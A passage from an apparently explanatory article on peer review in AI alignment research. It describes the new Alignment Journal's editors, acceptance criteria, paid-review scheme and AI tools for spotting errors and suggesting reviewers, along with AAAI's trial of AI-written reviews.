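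Another abstract, by Rif Saurous, deals with a possible overstatement. The paper presents a mathematical model in which general capabilities appear abruptly once an AI model is large enough. Saurous points out that the mathematical model involves no learning and only describes the best way to divide a fixed capacity between general and specialized skills. He adds that the paper doesn't explain why the jump occurs, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. Daniel Herrmann's abstract for Demski's paper was just as direct about the paper's strong assumptions.

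The journal chose these three examples to advertise the format, so the average abstract may be less informative. The organizers had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over the wording, but there were very few.

### The Alignment Journal

The same people then set out to start a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. Its eight senior editors control scholarly decisions, and it has two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the paper comparing reward functions to incomplete contracts. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe bring expertise from established academic fields. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

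The editors require papers to be correct, offer insight into intelligent systems, and have value. Correctness includes giving caveats the prominence they deserve, in the abstract if necessary. A paper has value, by their definition, if it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A submission should make a claim that would still matter even if any particular model or dataset were deleted. A theorem qualifies, and so does "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

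The correctness rule addresses overstatement more directly than the forums do. If a referee had applied it, Wentworth could not have kept the phrase "basically proven". The editors also want more negative results, such as counterexamples and refutations of published work. Gillen and Harwood's discovery that the natural latents proof was wrong fits this description well, though few journals would be eager to print such a result.

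Unusually, the editors don't strictly require novelty, and will accept work that translates or synthesizes existing ideas if it meets the other criteria. A forum author who brought Holmström and Milgrom's results to alignment researchers could therefore publish without presenting them as new. This removes one reason to hide the use of earlier work. It doesn't help when an author is unaware that earlier work covers the same ideas, and the reviewer then has to recognize the overlap.

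Many forum posts would not qualify. Before review, the editors reject surveys without deep synthesis and essays on research agendas or positions that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Authors must also post a preprint on arXiv or one of four other archives before they submit. This rule could have blocked conceptual work, because arXiv's computer science section now requires it to be peer reviewed first, but the journal exempts types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't allow.

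### What the journal pays for

In its plans, the Alignment Journal expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 per review. One possible scheme starts at $100 plus $20 per page and doubles this for an excellent review. It then adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early by a reviewer who also writes the abstract, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

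The planners thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, because a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, so reviewing adds between 1.5% and 6% to the cost. For a forum post written in 20 hours, the review could easily cost more than the writing did. At $3,000 per post, it would cost $588,000 to cover the 196 posts from 2024 that got a review and a positive vote total in LessWrong's annual Review. A philanthropist could afford that, but it wouldn't be sensible to pay for reviews of all 4,826 posts from that year.

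The planners listed other risks. Reviewers might argue about whether their work was excellent, or suspect that editors were rewarding friends. Academics might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Government employees and some foreign students may not accept payment, though they could direct it to a charity. The planners said they would change or abandon the payments if these problems became serious.

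During a review, the reviewers are anonymous and the discussion is confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. The authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. If they can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing, so the harshest abstracts may never appear while the preprints they criticize stay online. A tentative rule would let reviewers adapt their comments and post them publicly, much as Schwarz did with his report on functional decision theory.

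### Software that looks for reviewers and errors

The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, and to concentrate on tools that these users couldn't easily replicate. The main exception is a tool that would help editors find easily checked mistakes before they send a paper out for review. Reviewers may also get a report from a specialized AI service, at about $30 per paper, but only after they submit their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgment. Riedel expected that editors could at first reject poor submissions, including AI-generated ones, by hand.

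A much larger trial suggests that software is better at finding errors than at recognizing old ideas. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labeled AI review, without a score, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and one of the biggest differences was in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at assessing novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI had changed their evaluation.

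Citation checkers don't fill this gap. Many can confirm that a cited paper exists, and a few newer ones are designed to check whether it supports the claim. Thomas and Kwa wouldn't have learned about Dawid from either kind, because they hadn't cited him.

The journal's tool for finding reviewers is the one most likely to catch a rediscovery. The journal wants a language model to suggest people in neighboring fields whom an editor wouldn't think of, since these models contain a great deal of information about researchers' public work and can translate concepts between fields. If the model suggests a Bayesian statistician for a manuscript about proxies and extreme scores, the statistician may recognize the theorem. An editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds. The journal calls its early results promising but has published no figures on how often the suggested reviewers find missing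 literature.

### Who will review the papers

Many of the people running the journal already know one another. ILIAD provides much of the journal's operational support, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for its first year, and Daniel Murfet, a senior editor, was on the ODYSSEY attendee list. Critics who think that alignment researchers mostly hear from sympathetic readers could reasonably ask whether the journal will just appoint those same readers as referees and pay them.

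The journal's plans include some protection against this. Editors will usually invite at most one reviewer whom the author suggested. They also hope that the fees will persuade experts who doubt the journal's worth to review for it, which karma can't do. Open Philanthropy found eight outside experts to read MIRI's papers, so it is possible to recruit outsiders. The journal also lists manuscripts publicly and lets researchers volunteer to review them. This should attract motivated reviewers, but they will tend to be people who already follow alignment research. The planners admit that volunteers may be biased, but argue that author-suggested reviewers are probably worse.

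MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open to everyone. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review and no published ones. Editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places. One manuscript extends an earlier theorem that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its environment, and its abstract specifies the two assumptions the authors removed. Another reviews the limitations of 23 proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. Editors had found two of its three reviewers.

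*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, also on the list, studies when optimizing an imperfect proxy for human values leads to catastrophe. Statisticians and economists have worked on closely related questions for decades, so the paper will be a good test of whether the editors can find referees who know that literature. The paper had no reviewers yet.
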